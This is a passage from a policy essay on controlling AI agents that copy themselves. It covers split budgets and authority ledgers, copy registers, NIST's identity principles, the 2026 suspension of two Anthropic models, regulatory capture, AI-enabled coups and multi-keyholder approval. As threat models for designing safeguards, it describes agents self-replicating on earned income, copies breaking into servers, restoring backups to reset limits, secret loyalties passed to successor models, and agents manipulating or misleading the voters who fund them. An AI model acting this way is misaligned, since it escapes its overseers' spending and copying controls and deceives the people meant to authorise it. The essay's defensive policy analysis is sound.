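A spending limit also limits copying, because each copy costs money to run. Running a medium-sized model on two H100 chips costs $5 to $8 an hour, so $100 would last only about 12 to 20 hours.

An agent with an income could keep running much longer. If a copy earns $16 an hour and pays $8 to rent chips, the surplus pays for a second copy, and those two can pay for two more. Every copy would rent its chips through an ordinary, paid-up customer account. Compute licences might not stop this, because all the rented chips could be validly licensed.

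The simplest answer is to send an agent's earnings to the responsible person and let her decide whether to raise its budget. The list of permitted acts can also leave out renting servers, which an agent that buys machine parts doesn't need to do. The agent could still pay someone else to rent a server for it, but only if the payment passed as one for machine parts.

### When one agent becomes 31

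The hardest technical problem is enforcing these limits when an agent starts other agents. If an agent starts five sub-agents and each of those starts five more, there are 31 agents. If every new agent gets a copy of the original credential, together they may spend $3,100, although the user agreed to $100. One more generation would make 156 agents with $15,600. At the rental prices above, $3,100 would keep a copy running for 16 to 26 days.

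Dividing the limit keeps the total at $100. The first agent could keep $10 and give $18 to each of its five sub-agents. Each sub-agent could keep $3 and give $3 to each of its own five sub-agents. The total is 10 + 5 × 3 + 25 × 3 = 100.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes six limits that may only shrink as agents pass them on. They cover the number of generations, the total damage an agent's actions could do, irreversible actions, the sensitivity of the data, the mixing of different domains, and the cost of compute. This rule stops a sub-agent from having more authority than its parent, but it doesn't cap what several sub-agents do in total. Five sub-agents with $99 each could still spend $495. Limiting an agent and its sub-agents together requires a running total, so in this design the surrounding system, which the agents don't control, records past actions and checks that record before each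 new one.

Dividing the money among sub-agents can leave one with only $3 when it needs $5 for a part, while others hold money they'll never use. A shared budget avoids this, but then every payment has to wait for one ledger, and a fault in that ledger stops all the agents. Alternatively, the parent agent can take back unused money.

Taking back a sub-agent's money is risky when messages arrive late. Suppose a sub-agent with $18 places an order and stops responding. After an hour, the parent assumes that the order failed, takes the $18 back and gives it to another sub-agent, which spends it. Then the first order goes through, and the agents have spent $36 from an $18 budget.

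*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) deals with this by refusing to treat elapsed time as proof that a payment failed. Until someone finds out what happened, the money counts as quarantined, which means neither spent nor available. At every moment the ledger must satisfy

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued.

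In the example, $18 of the $100 would stay in quarantine and be forfeited if nobody could ever establish what happened, which is annoying but safe. The paper also cites earlier work that documented 63 budget overruns in systems in everyday use.

### Replacing, splitting and restoring an agent

When agents modify themselves, it's no longer obvious which agent a limit belongs to. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, treat each version of an agent as a separate holder of authority, with its own serial number and a single parent. A new version gets only its parent's remaining authority. The table applies their rules to an agent that has spent $40 of its $100 limit.

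| What happens | What goes wrong if authority is simply copied | Zhu and Wang's rule |
|---|---|---|
| A new version replaces the agent | Both versions run for a moment, each with $60 | The ledger retires the old version and activates the new one in a single step |
| The agent splits in two | Each half gets $60, or $120 in all | The two budgets can't add up to more than $60, and the original retires |
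| Someone restores yesterday's backup | The budget returns to $100 | The restored version counts as a new agent with at most $60 |
| The user withdraws permission | A sub-agent that was offline returns with its old credential | The ledger rejects any agent with a revoked ancestor |

Without the rule about backups, an agent could refill its budget at any time by restoring an old copy of itself.

Revocation works because each agent's record lists all its ancestors. If the user revokes one of the five original sub-agents, that sub-agent and the five it started lose their authority. If she revokes the first agent, all 31 lose it. Nobody has to find the revoked agents first. They may keep running, but they can no longer make payments or do anything else that requires a check.

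Unlike money, permissions can combine to allow something nobody approved. If one sub-agent is allowed to read customer files and another is allowed to send emails outside the company, together they can leak the files. Zhu and Wang therefore describe a permission as a whole action, such as reading particular data and sending it to a particular place, and agents that work together can't combine their permissions to create a new one.

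Some of these rules are awkward for ordinary sub-agents. An agent that splits must retire, so it could supervise its five helpers only by returning as a sixth successor. In the prototype, only one active agent at a time can hold a given permission, so the helpers would need separate permissions such as "buy bearings" and "buy gears". The general theory is more flexible than the prototype.

Zhu and Wang prove that their rules conserve authority, given ten assumptions. The main two are that every important action passes through a checkpoint and that the registry has a record of every descendant before it becomes active. Both assumptions fail if a copy escapes to a stranger's machine.

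The prototype made the expected decision in all 32 prepared cases, each run in two ways. Zhu and Wang also tried it on one modification made by the Darwin Gödel Machine. These results suggest that the bookkeeping works, but they don't show how well the prototype would withstand an attack, because it doesn't verify the identity of programs that contact it.

### Deciding before the copies exist

Agents can copy themselves too fast for anyone to consider each request, so Blycha and colleagues propose that a responsible person set a written policy in advance on how many copies an agent may make. Software would then check every proposed copy against that policy.

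Their proposal binds agents directly only in that this check comes before the agent acts, whereas a court judges afterwards. The law would treat an agent as a registered object, not a legal person. It would prohibit copying without registration, and each copy or sub-agent would need its own entry in the register, listed under its parent's, before it did anything. A registered agent couldn't pass on messages or payments for an unregistered copy.

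The policy would state whether the agent may copy itself, for what purpose, how many times and for how many generations. It would also state which models and machines the copies may use, how much each may spend and when its credential expires. A shop might allow its ordering agent to make 20 copies over at most two generations, all running on the shop's own cloud account, with a shared budget of $500 and credentials that last a day. Because this is a class permission, it suits acts that take less than a second.

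The proposal is only partly centralised. A law would require registration and set a minimum standard, and each company would write its own policy above that. Unless the minimum included a cap, a company could presumably allow itself a million copies, as long as it registered each one. This is far less than the "absolute and complete" centralised control that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want, but a regulator would at least know how many copies each company had made.

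Rules written in advance also leave gaps. Blycha and colleagues describe an agent that runs an online business. It could keep to its spending limit, deal only with approved partners and still make its money by misleading customers about prices. They propose software that compares such conduct with a standard written in ordinary language and sends doubtful cases to the responsible person.

She may not have time for all these requests. If 31 agents each send her two an hour, she gets about one a minute, and with 156 agents she gets one about every 12 seconds. An August blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned that people who see too many requests may start approving them by reflex, according to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* (2026). The post describes an alternative called a "flight plan", in which someone approves a range of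 actions beforehand and the system stops any agent that goes outside that range.

Blycha and colleagues would cap the total number of questions from a whole family of agents, so that making more copies doesn't produce more questions. If the agents exceeded the cap, they would lose some of their permissions or have to stop copying until the person answering them caught up. No agent could approve a request from its own copy. These rules are sensible, but the team hasn't yet run the simulations it plans to test the design. The scheme also relies on two protocols that a single company, Nooriam, developed and maintains.

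### Recording what each agent inherited

A record of who authorised whom doesn't show what an agent has inherited. If an engineer copies one agent's notes into an unrelated agent, the second may pick up the first one's habits without getting any of its authority. Zhu and Wang separate descent through authority from descent through inherited material, and their protection depends only on authority. The inherited material matters more to anyone worried about agents evolving.

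Rana and Singh propose requiring developers of high-impact agent systems to track the descent of system prompts, memories, tool libraries, adapters (small add-on files of weights), merged models, reward models and deployment settings. If someone found a dangerous habit in one agent, the developer could then look up every agent that had received the same notes or adapter, including some that a register of authorised copies would miss.

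They would also make release depend on several conditions:

- Agents can't acquire cloud resources on their own.
- They can't deploy themselves without supervision.
- Every variant carries a signature and can be revoked.
- Agents run in a sandbox, and someone independent logs their high-risk use of tools.
- Developers plan shutdown tests in advance and check that the system still accepts correction in unfamiliar conditions.

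Rana and Singh call these conditions thresholds, but their short letter gives no numbers for them and doesn't say which systems count as high-impact. Some of the conditions are still easy to check. For example, an inspector can find out whether an agent is able to open a cloud account much more easily than whether it might try to.

The ban on acquiring cloud resources probably does the most to limit copying, but it may be hard to apply. If an engineer gives an agent access to a cloud account with a $10,000 limit and the agent uses it to rent 50 machines, it isn't clear whether the agent acquired them on its own. A class permission that named the account, the number of machines and the budget would settle the question. It would also let a data-analysis agent rent an extra machine for an hour without someone having to approve it at the time.

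### What exists so far

Most of the practical work is voluntary. In February 2026 NIST asked for comments on how existing identity standards could apply to agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards* (2026) lists several candidates, including OAuth, which gives one program limited access to another, and OpenID Connect, which confirms who is logging in.

More than 600 responses followed, and on 27 October NIST published ten principles. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) reports that under these principles, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it shouldn't be able to alter the record of what it has done. NIST accepts that current standards and technology don't fully meet all of the principles. They mainly concern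 what an agent is allowed to access, so a company could probably follow them all and still run as many agents as it liked.

A spending limit for AI agents is hard to enforce if nobody knows which payments an agent made. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organisations couldn't clearly distinguish their agents' actions from people's.

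Private companies have built some of the tools. Nvidia launched software in September that confines each agent to a sandbox and issues new credentials whenever the sandbox restarts. With separate monitoring hardware, it can also quarantine an agent that tries to leave. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025. The user signs a "mandate" that sets out what an agent may buy and on what terms, and others involved in the payment can check it.

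Governments have done less. In June Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, backed a plan to give agents official ID codes. An agent's owner could, for example, limit it to viewing data or let it draw up payments up to a fixed amount (ERR News, *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents*, 2026). In *Built for Delegation* (2026), Ilves, a former chief information officer of Estonia, gives his personal view that the plan only extends the country's existing system for acting on someone else's behalf. He says it gives agents no new rights or legal personhood, although some headlines announced legal rights for bots.

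In October an Australian parliamentary committee called for better accountability for AI agents, citing an agent's unauthorised access to data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

| Scheme | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's ten principles | Voluntary, from a government agency | Published in October 2026 |
| Nvidia's agent safety software | Private and voluntary | Launched in September 2026 |
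| Google's Agent Payments Protocol | Private and voluntary | Announced in September 2025 |
| Estonia's ID codes for agents | Central | Planned, with no start date given at the announcement |
| Vietnam's draft law on electronic identity, which would cover software | Central | Presented to the National Assembly in October 2026 |
| EU database of high-risk AI systems | Central and compulsory for the systems it covers | Part of the AI Act |
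| Blycha and colleagues' register | Central registration with private limits | Proposal |

Of these, only the last would forbid an agent from copying itself without registering the copy. The EU database comes closest to a compulsory register, but it lists systems and their providers, doesn't monitor what a system does once it is running, and probably leaves out most agents.

Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes a much more centralised scheme. Every high-risk deployment would need a signed, expiring certificate that a hospital or port could check before using the system. To get one, the system would have to reach a minimum score on risk, alignment, effects on others, control and auditability. As written, the formula would reject systems whose risk is too low, because a higher risk score means more expected harm. Presumably the risk scale should be reversed. The error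 is easy to correct on paper, but it would be serious in software that issued certificates automatically.

How centralized the ledger needs to be depends on where the agents spend. A company can use a private ledger to keep its own agents within a total budget. But if a user sets a $100 limit at each of ten banks, her agent can spend $1,000, and no bank can see the total. To keep the total to $100, either the banks have to share a ledger or she has to divide the $100 among them herself. A legal limit on what any one person's agents could spend would need a shared ledger, because someone trying to evade it wouldn't divide the money honestly.

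### An agent that nobody registered

Blycha and colleagues expect harm to fall in proportion to the share of agents that are registered. That may be right for fraud, because each shop that refuses unregistered agents is one less victim. It seems too hopeful for copying, because an agent needs only one willing provider. A copy of an open-weight model running on a stranger's computer with no credential might need a server. If 95 out of 100 cloud providers refuse unregistered agents, it will soon find one of the other five. But a government can watch five providers more easily than 100.

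The agent may also pass itself off as a person. A provider that can't tell the difference has to identify every customer or accept some agents by mistake. An agent that breaks into a server doesn't need a credential, and all the successful copies in Palisade's tests got onto their machines that way. Blycha and colleagues accept that their scheme can't keep an open-weight model off hardware outside the system. The scheme can still make it harder for such a copy to earn and spend money.

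### A stolen credential

Some credentials work for anyone who has them. @IT describes a safer kind that works only with a private key, so a thief who copies just the credential can't use it. This doesn't help if the key is stored in a file next to the agent, because anyone who copies the whole agent copies the key too. Keeping the key inside a chip that doesn't release it would stop a copy on another machine from using the credential.

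A conserved budget limits the loss even if the identity check fails. Ten clones that present the same credential all draw on the same $100 budget. Under Zhu and Wang's rules, they would share one ledger entry, however many machines they ran on. This protection covers only resources that run out, and permission to read a customer file doesn't shrink with use. Ten clones can therefore read ten times as many files, and only a short expiry time or revocation will stop them.

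News of a revocation takes time to reach every supplier. Blycha and colleagues point out that, under common law, someone who has presented an agent as authorised can remain bound by its deals with a supplier who hasn't heard that the authority has ended. An owner who notices suspicious orders and revokes her agent's authority at noon might therefore still have to pay for orders it places at 12:05.

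### A borrowed account

The easiest way around a spending limit for agents is to use a person's account, often with no bad intentions on the person's part. According to Bug's *Estonija prva u svijetu uvodi digitalni ID za AI agente*, an agent in Estonia currently has to borrow someone's entire digital identity to act for them, because the system assumes that only people have identities. Someone who wants an agent to pay one bill must trust it with everything else. A credential that covered only the bill would be safer and hardly more trouble, so most honest people would probably use it if their bank accepted it.

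An agent that runs on its owner's computer, with her permissions, is harder to deal with. @IT reports that NIST sees such agents as difficult to track in a central register because their actions look like their owners'. A bank might notice an account that placed 40 orders in a minute, but it would be much less likely to notice an agent that placed three a day.

Some people will lend their accounts knowingly, perhaps for a share of what the agent earns, much as people already rent out bank accounts to money launderers. The agent then has the lender's spending limit, which may be far above $100, and a real name that passes every identity check. If the law makes lenders liable, registration gives a court somebody to hold responsible for harm the agent does. Liability will discourage people who have a house and a salary to lose, but an agent can choose a lender who has neither.

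## The risk of concentrated power in the permission-giver

Borrowed accounts and stolen credentials are problems for a permission-giver that is too weak. Many critics are more afraid of one that works. Their objection goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems will do a growing share of the world's work, research and fighting.
2. Whoever decides which systems may exist, how many copies may run and what they may spend will therefore control much of all three.
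3. Such power attracts people who want to misuse it and tempts those who already hold it.
4. It is hard to take back, because the holder can use it against anyone who tries.
5. So the remedy may be worse than the danger.

An authority that can only refuse permission has limited control. The US Food and Drug Administration can keep any new drug off the market, but it doesn't run American medicine. Refusing selectively, however, can give an authority nearly as much control as issuing orders. If ten companies apply to train a frontier model and the authority approves one, it has chosen the winner. It can also ask for favours in return for approval. The risk is greater with AI than with drugs, because an AI system might help the authority that approves it stay in power.

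The objection that a permission regime concentrates too much power depends on how much risk the regime would remove and how much it would add. Suppose uncontrolled copying has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a permission regime would halve it. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance of someone capturing the permission-giver, and a 20% chance that whoever did so would permanently end democracy. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the regime adds as much risk as it removes, one percentage point. Nobody knows the real figures, but the objection can succeed even if capture is unlikely, and making capture much less likely would answer it.

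### Two models switched off in June

A government can abuse the power to refuse permission, or use it in a way that outsiders can't distinguish from abuse. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity, and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went to the public. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter.

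Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the letter, which required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get an individual licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties. The licence requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

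The letter cited export laws but gave no reason for the order. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic could only guess that officials had learnt of a way round Fable 5's safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code that exploited one of them. When Anthropic repeated the test, every model it tried, including some much weaker ones, could write the same exploit.

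This is the company's own account, and the company had good reason to play the problem down. The law firm Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave the government's worry about foreign military intelligence some factual basis. But its *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for a licence requirement on these grounds that covers every foreigner in the world. The Commerce Department, the permission-giver here, relied on laws written for something else. It had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to let it regulate such access.

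On 26 June Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", according to a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models were back the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

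The two sides had already clashed in March, when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal judge blocked a wider ban on government use of Claude, writing that the measures "appear designed to punish Anthropic" (Fortune, 2026).

None of this proves that the June order was also a punishment. Officials may have been alarmed by a report they couldn't assess quickly, and they lifted the controls within three weeks, after Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards. But nobody outside the government could tell which explanation was right, and a company facing that uncertainty has little choice but to offer concessions. Sometimes the government can get a company to restrict a model without an order. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners that month because officials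 asked it to, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process wasn't quite "optimal".

The June order restricted who could use the models but did not cover copying them or building successors. An authority that also controlled those acts would have a much stronger form of the same power. Some European lawmakers already called the existing power a "kill switch" because Washington had cut off their citizens along with everyone else.

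### Capture by the leading companies

Companies can also gain control of the body meant to restrain them. To judge a frontier model, officials need experts, chips for testing and an agreed way to measure faults, and the leading companies have most of these. In its settlement with the government, Anthropic promised to lend technical staff to government evaluators and provide them with a large amount of compute. It is also drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks (methods of getting round a model's safeguards) with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. This help probably improves the tests, but it also makes it harder for the government to refuse the next model from a company whose staff, chips and definitions it relies on.

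Permission rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors even if nobody intends it. An application that costs $5 million takes 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, answers that a high compute threshold would limit the rules to about five to ten very large companies, which spend far more on development than they would on compliance. However, a group that small can also agree fairly easily on what to lobby for.

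In October Politico revealed that Anthropic had been circulating a draft bill of its own. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* describe how the government could stop a model under it:

1. Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, periodically examine each frontier company and its models.
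2. If they find an imminent risk of a kind the bill lists, they tell the department within 72 hours.
3. If the department agrees, it takes the evidence to a federal judge in Washington.
4. The judge decides whether to suspend the model.

The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could halt a model.

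If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, the June order would almost certainly have failed this test, so the draft can be read as protection against another order like it. But the draft might protect companies just as well when the danger is real. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* notes that none of this year's incidents caused mass casualties or billions of dollars of damage. To stop OpenAI's tests after the first alert in June, the department would have had to persuade a judge that something far worse than the eventual attack on Hugging Face was about to happen.

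Charlie Bullock of LawAI called Anthropic's draft AI bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that others were "viscerally angry" because they thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. By 20 October Anthropic had said it would revise the bill. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* makes the more general point that a company the bill would regulate had written it.

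The draft would also let companies pay their own evaluators, provided the fee didn't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a good report, but an evaluator would still have a reason to please the company if it could hire someone else next year. In a field experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were often above it. The researchers then assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Anthropic's draft could adopt the same arrangement at no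 extra cost to developers, who could pay the same fees into a fund.

### A coup with fewer people

A coup has always needed a lot of people. Soldiers have to follow orders and technicians have to keep essential services running, and any of them may refuse or warn somebody. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the jobs of soldiers and technicians. AI systems might be openly loyal to the head of a company or a state. They might have secret loyalties, which they could pass on to the successors they help to train. Or a few people might have sole access to the best systems for cyberattacks, weapons design and strategic planning.

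Suppose each person in a plot has a 1% chance of exposing it. A plot that needs 1,000 people has about one chance in 23,000 of staying secret. If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only 20 people, its chance of staying secret is 82%.

A permission-giver could make a coup easier. It could give one project sole access to the most powerful systems by approving it and refusing its rivals, and plotters could use its chip register to find every large competing system. But without any outside control, the head of a leading company could also attempt a coup, perhaps without anyone knowing. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want independent experts to check models for secret loyalties, and several institutions to share access to the most powerful ones. Both measures need a body with the authority to inspect companies. The danger of a coup is therefore a strong argument against a permission-giver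 that answers to one person or runs frontier systems itself, but not against requiring permission in general.

### Rule without end

Tyrannies have usually ended because the tyrant died, his heirs wanted something else or his officials stopped obeying. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could remove all of these causes. An institution could store its founders' values in a digital mind and use error-correcting codes to keep it intact. AI systems built to share those values could do every job the institution needed. If their values seemed to be drifting, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original mind and ask what it would have wanted.

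The paper argues that such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if it also had uncontested military and economic power. This assumes that someone has learnt to give AI systems the values they intend. The paper argues only that such an institution is feasible, not that anybody is likely to build one.

To stay dominant, the institution would have to stop others from building one of similar strength. A world body that decided who could build advanced AI would already have much of this power, while a national office that approved training runs and could be abolished by the next parliament would have very little. The risk of entrenchment therefore rises with the body's reach, and with how much of its work it gives to AI systems. Having people sign approvals and enforce refusals would help, because people retire and change their minds.

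*AGI and Lock-in* also describes a use for stability. An institution could be built to keep future decisions democratic, and liberal democracy may need one to survive in the long run.

### Bostrom's case for a single decision-maker

Nick Bostrom goes further in defending central power. In *What Is a Singleton?* (2006), he defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent threats to its supremacy and control the major features of its territory, including taxes. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a democratic world government, or even a set of moral rules that the whole world enforces.

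Bostrom argues that some problems can be solved only by an authority that covers everyone. Countries in an arms race may all want to stop, but none dares to stop first. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he argues that competition could gradually fill the world with beings that reproduce efficiently and have little of what we value, such as play, friendship or even consciousness. A country that supported less efficient ways of life would fall behind one that didn't, so only such an authority could protect those ways of life indefinitely.

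Bostrom accepts that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. The risk is greater because a singleton, as he defines it, can defeat every threat to its supremacy, including people who want to replace it for good reasons. Controlling AI reproduction may not need that much power. It needs the same rules everywhere, which a treaty can sometimes provide. Every country has ratified the Montreal Protocol, which phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and no world government had to enforce it. But industry soon found affordable substitutes for those chemicals. A country that secretly built better AI might gain far more than one that secretly made refrigerants, so an AI treaty would need much stronger enforcement, which would bring it closer to the singleton Bostrom describes.

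### Courts, published reasons and expiry dates

Brivael Le Pogam complained that Amodei's plan aligns the AI but not the officials. Constitutions are largely attempts to align officials, so supporters of central permission can borrow from them.

Court review is the most familiar method, and Anthropic's experience suggests that it works unevenly. In March a judge blocked the government's wider ban within weeks. In April an appeals court refused to pause the Pentagon's designation, according to News Ghana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models*. After the June order, a customer with employees in Canada sued, but the department lifted the controls after 18 days, sooner than many lawsuits reach a first hearing. Anthropic itself complied and negotiated. Bove notes that it was preparing to sell shares to the public and that open hostility with the administration could have interfered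 with the sale. Companies also have good reason not to challenge a regulator whose approval they will soon need again.

Requiring a judge's order first, as Anthropic's draft does, avoids this problem but takes time. If escaped copies double every five days, and the report, the department's decision and the hearing take ten days in total, there will be four times as many copies when the hearing ends. A law could instead let the department order a model stopped immediately, with the order lapsing after seven days unless a judge extended it. American judges already issue temporary restraining orders of up to 14 days without hearing the other side.

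Anthropic said that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to everyone. If the department had published its standard in June, outsiders could have checked whether other companies' models failed it too. Officials can publish the standard and their conclusion but show the evidence only to the company and a judge, because details of an unfixed flaw would help attackers. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could issue a general control with technical thresholds, so that every developer would know what worries the government.

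Officials must renew an order that expires after 30 days if they want to keep it, but one that lasts "until further notice" continues if they do nothing. The law behind the whole regime can also expire, for example after five years, so that its supporters must win a vote to keep it instead of its opponents having to win one to repeal it. Legislatures often renew such laws without much thought, however. Congress repeatedly extended the surveillance powers of the 2001 Patriot Act that were due to expire, and some of them lasted until 2020.

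Even after the law expires, chips built to work only with a signed licence would still need one, so whoever has the signing key would still control whether they run. Chips could have a built-in date after which they run without a licence, but then an emergency extension of the law couldn't cover them. This is a reason to try identity checks and inspections first, since a parliament can end those by withdrawing the inspectors' authority.

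### International permission bodies

A company or government may find it harder to capture a body that answers to many countries. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation that would certify countries and leave the licensing of companies to national regulators. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. A country that didn't enforce these restrictions might lose its own certificate, so it couldn't easily leave enforcement to others. The board would include countries with and without frontier companies, along with technical experts and civil society. One of the board's purposes would be to stop members from using the organisation for unrelated political ends.

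This spreads power quite well, but a minimum standard mostly identifies governments that regulate too little. A regulator that punished a company for criticising it could still meet the standard. One of the proposal's models, the Financial Action Task Force, sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, and some governments have used those standards as an excuse to restrict charities and campaign groups. The AI organisation could reduce this risk by certifying a country only if its regulator also published reasons for its decisions and allowed appeals.

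Belfield describes a similar agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. National regulators might eventually have to approve each frontier training run in advance, as they do rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. The agency would monitor these regulators, and only countries with a certified system could import the best chips. This restriction would give the agency power over other countries, but the countries that make the chips would have to enforce it. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the controlled nuclear goods has six to 59 manufacturers. The governments of the countries where those few companies are based could ignore the agency if they disagreed with it.

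Belfield also considers a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together. He thinks it could be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project run by one company or one country. That seems plausible, but the same governments would own the strongest models and control everyone else's access to chips. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's worry about sole access would apply to the alliance, and much more strongly if one member came to dominate it.

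### How many keyholders?

The permission-giver could also be several bodies that must agree. Suppose there are five, each with an independent 5% chance of capture, and any approval needs three of them. Captured bodies can approve something alone only if at least three of the five are captured. The chance of that is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116,

or about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single body. In the comparison at the start of this section, the regime would then add about 0.02 percentage points of risk instead of a full point.

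The danger includes refusing too much as well as approving too much. In June the government used its power to refuse, so the table also shows the chance that captured bodies could block everything. The last column assumes that no body is captured, but that each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing a safe request or failing to answer it.

| Approvals needed | Captured bodies can approve alone | Captured bodies can block everything | A safe request fails |
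|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% | 41% |

Requiring approval from three of five keyholders does better than relying on a single body in every column. Requiring more signatures makes a bad approval still less likely, but it soon produces deadlock. If all keyholders must agree, adding more makes deadlock more likely, and with ten, 65% of safe requests would fail. Deadlock is even more likely when keyholders disagree about substance. If five bodies each independently support half of all contested requests, at least three will agree on 50% of those requests, but all five will agree on only 3%. The UN Security Council has a similar problem, because any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. If each had an independent 20% chance of objecting, only a third of resolutions would escape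 a veto.

These figures are correct only if the captures are independent. If the bodies were always captured together, five would be no safer than one. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance of an event that captures all five, and that each body's total risk is still 5%. The chance that captured bodies can approve alone then rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Requiring four signatures would lower it only to 1.0%, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared event.

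Several keyholders could be compromised at once through something they share. One president might appoint three of the five heads, or one government might fund most of the bodies. They might all use signing software from the same supplier. If they all used the same AI model to assess applications, a secret loyalty in that model could capture all of them without any official knowing. Keyholders should therefore differ in who appoints them, who funds them and which tools they use. These differences matter more than increasing the number of keyholders to seven or nine.

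Dividing permission among several keyholders also doesn't restrain a government that can act without them. If five bodies had controlled AI licences in June, the Commerce Department could still have sent its letter under export law. A law that creates keyholders would need to limit such powers too, much as Anthropic's draft would stop other agencies from halting a model.

### Letting the people affected decide

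The most unusual proposal would give the decision to the people an AI agent affects. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, design a system in which an agent gets computing power for a limited period, and only while enough people support it. Each verified person has some tokens. Those who benefit from the agent can spend tokens to authorise it, and those it harms can spend them to stop it. The system measures each side's support by adding the square roots of the contributions and squaring the total:

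support = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)².

Broad support can outweigh wealth. Five supporters who give four tokens each, or 20 in total, have a support of (5 × √4)² = 100. One rich opponent who gives 36 tokens has a support of only 36.

The agent may start if its support reaches a minimum and exceeds the opposition by a set margin. A smaller lead is enough to keep it running. A larger lead gives it more compute, but outside safety tests set a ceiling that no amount of support can raise. The agent runs under a compute licence, so it stops if people don't renew their consent. Its developer also posts a bond. If the agent does harm, the bond goes to opponents who suffered from it, and a developer that followed the rules owes nothing beyond the bond.

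The formula works only if each person has one identity. If the rich opponent could pose as nine people giving four tokens each, his support would rise from 36 to (9 × 2)² = 324, and he would win easily. Chandra and colleagues assume that some other system prevents this, which is a large assumption when AI systems can copy themselves and pass as people.

They acknowledge other limits. The scheme suits agents with a definable community and reversible effects, such as one that manages a town's electricity grid. They exclude weapons, personal assistants, general chatbots and any risk of catastrophic or irreversible harm, so the scheme could not be used to approve a copy of the weights on a stranger's hardware. Chips can show what an agent ran but not whether it hurt anyone, so someone trustworthy has to judge claims of harm. Low turnout could leave a small, unrepresentative group in charge.

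They call manipulation the main unsolved problem. A capable agent could persuade voters, invent public support or behave well only until the next vote, and then receive more computing power from people it had misled. Earlier research on paying for public projects offers no answer, because it dealt with projects such as dams and bridges, which can't influence decisions about their own funding.

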